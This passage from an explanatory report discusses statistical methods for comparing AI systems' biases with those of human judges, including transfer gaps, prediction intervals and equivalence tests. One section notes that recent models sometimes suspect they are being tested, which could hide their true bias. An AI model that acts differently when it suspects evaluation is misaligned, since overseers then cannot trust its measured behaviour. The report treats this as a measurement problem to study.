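Repeated runs can also make a result look more general than it is. The 768 responses from GPT-4o are not like 768 jurors, because they all come from one model with one set of habits. If n answers have an average correlation of r with each other, they carry about as much information as

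n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent answers. With a correlation of 0.5, a thousand runs are worth about two. They can measure that model's behaviour very precisely, which is enough for a court that plans to use it, but they say little about AI models in general.

*Generative Gap Filling* (2026) found that people disagreed with each other much more than models from different families did, even when the models had different settings and prompts. Agreement among three models, even from different companies, is therefore weaker support for an answer than agreement among three people.

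Running a model more times doesn't increase the number of cases tested. Posner and Saran used two cases, and Bessis and colleagues used six. If a model's order effect varied between cases with a standard deviation of 1 point, then with six cases the standard error of its estimated average effect across cases in general would be at least 1/√6, or about 0.4 points, however many times the researchers ran the model. Bessis and colleagues left this variation out of their analysis of the models, so their results are more certain for the six cases than for criminal cases as a whole.

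### Models that suspect a test

Recent models sometimes suspect they are being tested, and an invented trial that ends with a request for a rating from 1 to 10 could easily prompt that suspicion.

Suspicion of being tested matters if it changes the decision. The German employers favoured German names by 7 points with real applications but by almost nothing in a survey. If testing reduced a model's measured bias by 7 points but left the judges' unchanged, the comparison would make the AI look 7 points better than it was. If testing reduced both by 7 points, the errors would cancel out. Nobody has measured either reduction for legal decisions. A court could reduce the problem for the AI by putting the altered facts in ordinary-looking files and sending them through the system its staff normally use.

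The results also go out of date quickly. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, is the newest model in any of these comparisons, and the results for GPT-4o come from a model that was more than two years old by the end of 2026. Newer models did better on the car-accident case and on the order of evidence, but *LLMs on Trial* found no sign that models released later were less biased. A court therefore can't assume that a current system has kept or lost the flaws of an older one. It can test its own system on the same cases, which takes little work because the human answers already exist.

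## How can imperfect human evidence be turned into a usable baseline?

A court can measure precisely how its AI system behaves by running it on published test cases, but the human answers to those cases may come from law students or a few dozen judges in another country. To use those answers as a baseline, the court has to estimate how much its own judges would differ from the people tested, and how uncertain that estimate is.

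It can do this in four steps:

1. Name the target population and the flaw, for example the effect of an irrelevant hardship story on the rulings of the country's trial judges, in percentage points.
2. Run the AI on the materials that the human participants saw, in the same format.
3. Estimate the transfer gap between those participants and the judges.
4. Report a range for the difference between the AI and the judges, instead of a single number.

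### The transfer-gap model

When judges and students decide the same cases,

effect in judges = effect in students + transfer gap.

The gap here is the amount to add to the students' result, so a positive gap means judges are more biased than students. (This reverses the sign used earlier for simulated and real decisions.) Researchers can estimate the gap from past experiments that tested both groups, such as the one on the war-crimes appeal.

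Suppose that a hardship story shifts students' decisions by 10 percentage points, with a standard error of 3, and that in past experiments the judges' effect was on average 5 points larger than the students'. The best prediction for judges is then 15 points. If τ is the standard deviation of the gap from one experiment to another, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(3² + τ²).

If gaps vary with a standard deviation of 15 points, the margin is 30 points, and the judges' effect could be anywhere from −15 to 45. An AI system with an effect of 2 points might be far less biased than the judges or more biased, so the comparison is inconclusive. If the standard deviation is only 4 points, the margin is 10 points, the judges' effect could be from 5 to 25, and the AI looks less biased.

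Testing more students would hardly help in the first situation. Even if the students' effect were known exactly, the margin would fall only from 30.0 to 29.4 points.

Gaps in past experiments also vary by chance, because each experiment tested a limited number of people. To estimate τ, the standard deviation of the true gaps, researchers subtract the variance due to chance from the variance of the observed gaps. If the observed gaps have a standard deviation of 16 points and each has a standard error of 15, τ is about √(16² − 15²), or 5.6 points.

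Researchers can sometimes reduce the gap between lawyers and judges by weighting the sample. For example, a story might shift the decisions of criminal lawyers by 4 points and those of other lawyers by 14. If 20% of the lawyers tested practise criminal law, the average effect is 12 points. If 60% of the country's judges have a background in criminal law, weighting the lawyers to match gives an average of 8 points. Weighting works only if the researchers have measured every characteristic that affects both who took part and how strongly people respond. It also can't correct for experience on the bench, because none of the lawyers has any.

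Experiments on students and judges measure only the part of the gap that comes from testing different people, because the judges in them still decide invented cases. If moving from invented to real cases adds uncertainty with a standard deviation of 7 points, the range of 5 to 25 widens to −2 to 32, which includes an AI effect of 2. A court without evidence on how judges' decisions differ between invented and real cases should describe its baseline as one for judges in invented cases.

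### Too few past experiments

The example so far treats the average gap and its spread as known, but researchers have to estimate both, usually from very few experiments. Noma and Schwarzer (2026), in *Frequentist prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis via confidence-distribution propagation*, discuss a common formula for predicting the effect in a new study. With the students' standard error added, it becomes

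predicted effect ± t × √(SE²(students) + SE²(average gap) + τ²),

where t is close to 2 when there are many past experiments and grows when there are few. The table applies it to the example, on the generous assumption that each past experiment measured its own gap exactly.

| Past experiments on both groups | Range if gaps vary by 4 | Range if gaps vary by 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Average and spread known | 5 to 25 | −15 to 45 |
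| 20 | 4 to 26 | −18 to 48 |
| 10 | 3 to 27 | −22 to 52 |
| 6 | 0 to 30 | −31 to 61 |

With six past experiments, the AI's 2-point effect is inside the range even when the gaps vary little. With three, the t value is 12.7 and the margin is about 70 points, and with two, the formula gives no range.

Even these ranges may be too narrow, because the formula treats the estimated spread as if it were the true spread. In Noma and Schwarzer's simulations, intervals of this type missed the true effect much more often than they should have when there were few studies. Their alternative draws thousands of plausible values for the spread, uses each to draw a plausible average and then a plausible new effect, and takes the middle 95% of those new effects. They applied several methods to six trials of intravenous iron for heart failure. The average effect was beneficial, but every prediction interval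 included the possibility of no benefit in a new trial.

Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* that a 95% prediction interval covers 95% of plausible effects only on average, over many uses of the method. When there are few studies, most intervals cover nearly all the plausible effects, but some cover far fewer than 95%, and a reader can't tell which kind a report contains. They also warn that an estimated spread of zero is probably an underestimate.

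The formula also assumes that gaps follow a bell curve, as *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* points out. That assumption is doubtful if sympathy produces gaps in one direction and cultural loyalty in the other, as the experiments on students and judges suggest.

### Are past gaps a guide to the next one?

Some political scientists object to treating gaps as random draws. Slough and Tyson (2025), in *Sign-Congruence, External Validity, and Replication*, divide the difference between two studies' results into three parts: chance, a real difference between the settings, and a difference in the studies' designs. Only chance follows a known probability distribution. If two drug trials use different doses, for example, the doses will make their results differ, apart from any effect of chance or the patients.

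Even a small difference in design can provably make two studies find effects in opposite directions when the underlying mechanism works in the same direction in both places. Adding studies with different designs reduces the influence of chance but creates more opportunities for design differences to produce conflicting results. To learn whether an effect carries over from one place to another, researchers need studies that make the same comparison and measure the outcome in the same way.

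This is a strong objection to calculating a gap from unrelated experiments. If students read about a sick child and judges read about a lost job, the gap includes the difference between the stories. Giving both groups the same file removes that problem within each experiment. But different experiments use different files, and nothing guarantees that the next file will resemble them. A court should therefore use only past experiments on the same flaw and a similar task, and it may find only one or none.

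The court can still calculate how large the spread, τ, would have to be to overturn the result. In the example, the AI's effect is 13 points below the judges' predicted effect, and the margin of error stays below 13 points as long as τ is less than about 5.9. The court can then say that the AI looks less biased than judges if the gap between judges and students averages 5 points and rarely differs from that average by more than about 12 points. Readers can judge whether those conditions are believable without accepting that gaps are random draws.

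### Correcting substitutes with a few real judges

Researchers can use answers from a small sample of judges to correct the results from a large sample of students. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced a general method for combining many easily obtained predictions with a few true answers. Researchers measure the prediction error on cases where they have both, then use it to adjust the result from the large sample. Here, the students' answers serve as predictions of the judges' answers.

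Imagine that students decide 200 cases, each in a sympathetic and an unsympathetic version, and judges decide 20 of those cases, chosen at random. Sympathy shifts the students' decisions by 10 points on average across all 200 cases and by 12 points in the chosen 20. It shifts the judges' decisions by 17 points in the 20. The corrected estimate for judges across all 200 cases is

17 + λ × (10 − 12),

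where λ is the weight given to the students. With λ = 1, the estimate is 15 points. The students' answers suggest that the 20 cases happened to contain unusually moving stories, so the correction lowers the judges' figure.

The method needs many cases. If everyone decides the same single case, the students' result cancels out, because 10 + (17 − 10) is the judges' 17. The method also assumes that the 20 cases were chosen at random from the 200 and that the judges who take part represent the target population. It does not correct for the difference between simulated and real cases.

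Students help only if their effects rise and fall with the judges' from case to case. A newer version of the method chooses λ from the data and ignores the students if they seem uninformative. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, show that this choice has a cost when the small sample is very small. For normally distributed data with n true answers, the correlation must exceed

1/√(n − 2)

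for the correction to beat the true answers alone. That is 0.24 with 20 cases and 0.5 with six. They also found that using the same data to choose λ and to calculate the estimate tends to produce margins of error that are too narrow. Splitting the data avoids this but raises the required correlation to 0.35 with 20 cases.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which is about AI models that grade text, recommends a squared correlation of at least 0.4. At that level, the correction increases the effective size of the small sample by about half, so 20 cases would be as informative as about 30.

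That level would be hard to reach in real courts. If 20 judges decide each case, ten per version, the standard error of the effect in one case is about 22 points. Suppose the true effect varies between cases with a standard deviation of 10 points. Even if the students' effects correlated perfectly with the judges' true effects, their squared correlation with the judges' measured effects would be only 10²/(10² + 22²), or 0.17. Adding the student data would make the 20 cases as informative as 24 at most.

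An AI model could supply the predictions instead of students. Even using the model under test would not be circular, because the real judges' answers would correct its errors. But Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, report small gains so far. In a study of moral dilemmas, adding 100,000 AI-predicted decisions to 10,000 human ones gave at most the precision of 11,275 human decisions. They also ask whether researchers with enough human data to estimate the AI's errors reliably still need the AI.

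Without the correction, AI predictions are unsafe to use as a baseline, even if they have matched human results before. Hullman and colleagues cite a study of 156 experiments in which models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects found in people. The models also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) also concludes that uncorrected AI answers can't support inferences about a population.

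### Bounds from the direction of the gap

A court with no judges to test may still have good reason to believe that the gap has a particular direction. If judges are at least as swayed by sympathy as students are, then

effect in judges ≥ effect in students.

In the example, the students' effect is 10 points with a standard error of 3, so with 95% confidence it is at least 10 − 1.645 × 3, or about 5 points. The judges' effect is then also at least 5, so an AI with an effect of 2 is less biased. This conclusion doesn't depend on the size of the gap or on how much it varies, but it gives no upper limit for the judges and can't show how much less biased the AI is.

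If judges are instead no more biased than students, the judges' effect is at most about 15 points. An AI with an effect of 20 points would then be more biased than judges, but an AI with an effect of 2 points could be either more or less biased than they are.

The result depends on the direction of the adjustment, and the evidence for that direction differs by flaw. The war-crimes appeal suggests that student results understate judges' sympathy, while the experiments on cultural values suggest that they overstate judges' cultural bias. If the true gap in the example were −9 points, the judges' effect would be 1 point and the AI would be slightly more biased than they are. The evidence from German employers gives some reason to think that, compared with real cases, simulations understate biases people are ashamed of.

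Researchers can also infer the direction of an effect in judges by testing several substitute groups. If the effect is clearly positive in laypeople, students and lawyers, and the judges' effect lies between the smallest and largest of the three, then it is positive in judges too. The second condition is an assumption that can fail. In Kahan and colleagues' experiment, the public and the students both leaned towards their cultural values but the judges did not, so the judges' effect did not lie between those of the other two groups. Researchers should therefore include one group they expect to be less biased than judges and another they expect to be more biased.

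### Testing whether a difference is too small to matter

A court may only need to know that an AI is about as biased as its judges. Failing to find a significant difference doesn't establish this, because a small study can miss a large difference. An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim that the two are similar. Researchers choose a margin, ε, the largest difference they would regard as unimportant, and try to rule out every larger difference. *Equivalence Tests* describes the usual procedure of two one-sided tests, one for each direction. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) notes that passing both at the 5% level is the same as finding that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −ε and +ε.

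Suppose the margin is 5 points, and the AI's effect is 1 point smaller than the judges'. With a standard error of 2, the 90% interval runs from −4.3 to 2.3, so the two are equivalent for the court's purposes. With a standard error of 6, it runs from −10.9 to 8.9, and the court has shown neither a difference nor equivalence. The 31 judges in the war-crimes appeal were too few to show equivalence within any margin narrower than about 30 points.

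Often a court cares about only one direction. It may be content if the AI is less biased than its judges and want to rule out only that it is more than 5 points worse. This is a non-inferiority test, and the AI passes if

D + 1.645 × SE < ε,

where D is the AI's effect minus the judges'. In the worked example, D is −13. If gaps vary by 4, the left-hand side is −13 + 8, or −5, and the AI passes. If they vary by 15, it is −13 + 25, or 12, and the AI fails.

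Researchers have to fix the margin before they see the results, or they could choose one just wide enough for the models to pass. Chun and Elkins justified their 3-point margin for emotional appeals by citing tolerances in lending, emergency triage and grading. The models passed, which means the effect of the appeals was within 3 points of zero, but the test did not compare the models with loan officers.

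Another option is to base the margin on how much people disagree. *Honest and Reliable Evaluation and Expert Equivalence Testing* (2025), a study of software that detects seizures in newborn babies, derives its margin from the differences between human experts. A court could do the same with a noise audit, but inconsistent judges would then produce a wide margin and make the test easier for the AI to pass. A margin based on how much a wrong decision harms a defendant avoids that problem.

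### When agreement between methods adds confidence

No single method provides a complete baseline for judges, so a court will often want to combine several. Agreement between methods is weaker evidence if they could all be wrong for the same reason.

Suppose a court initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a bias exists. It has two methods of testing for the bias, each of which reports it 80% of the time when it exists and 20% of the time when it doesn't. One positive result raises the probability of bias to 80%. If the methods' errors are independent, a second positive result raises it to 16/17, or about 94%. If the methods always make the same errors, the probability stays at 80%.

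An experiment on judges and a study of court records provide nearly independent evidence, because their main weaknesses differ. If both show that judges treat foreign defendants more harshly, a sceptic needs a different explanation for each result.

Agreement is even more useful when the likely errors are in opposite directions. Judges may hide prejudice in an experiment, which makes the estimate too low, while unrecorded differences between crimes may make the estimate from court records too high. If the experiment gives 4 points and the records give 12, the true effect probably lies between them, and a court that only averaged the two figures would lose that range.

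Three questionnaires given to students, lawyers and laypeople are a much weaker combination, because all the participants know that the case is invented. If people hide the bias when they know this, all three questionnaires will miss it, however large the sample. The same problem arises when published studies agree because journals rejected the ones that found nothing, or when several AI models learned about judges from the same texts.

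### What to disclose and what to claim

Besides the design and recruitment details in Wei and colleagues' checklist, a report that uses substitute evidence should disclose:

- the target population, the people actually tested and the exact flaw measured
- any difference between what the humans and the AI saw, including instructions and earlier answers
- the AI's version, prompt, settings and number of runs
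- which past experiments supplied the transfer gap, why the researchers chose them, and which similar ones they left out
- the average gap, its spread and the uncertainty in both, or a statement that the spread is an assumption
- any margin for equivalence, the reason for it and the date when the researchers fixed it
- how much the spread or direction of the gap would have to change to reverse the conclusion

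The claim should then match the weakest step in the evidence.

| Evidence | Strongest justified claim |
|---|---|
| AI and students decided the same cases, with no usable estimate of the gap | The AI differs from students. Whether it differs from judges is unknown. |
| A well-supported range or direction for the gap puts the judges' effect above the AI's | The AI is probably less biased than judges, for this flaw and in simulated cases. |
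| The plausible range for judges includes the AI's effect | Unknown, unless the AI passes an equivalence or non-inferiority test. |
| A representative sample of judges decided the same cases, and the interval for D is entirely below zero | The AI is less biased than judges on these cases. |

Applying any of these claims to judges at work requires separate evidence about whether results from invented cases hold in real ones. When the answer is "unknown", the report should still give the range. An AI with an effect of 2 points falls inside the range for judges whether that range is −15 to 45 points or −2 to 6, but a court faces a much larger risk with the wider range.
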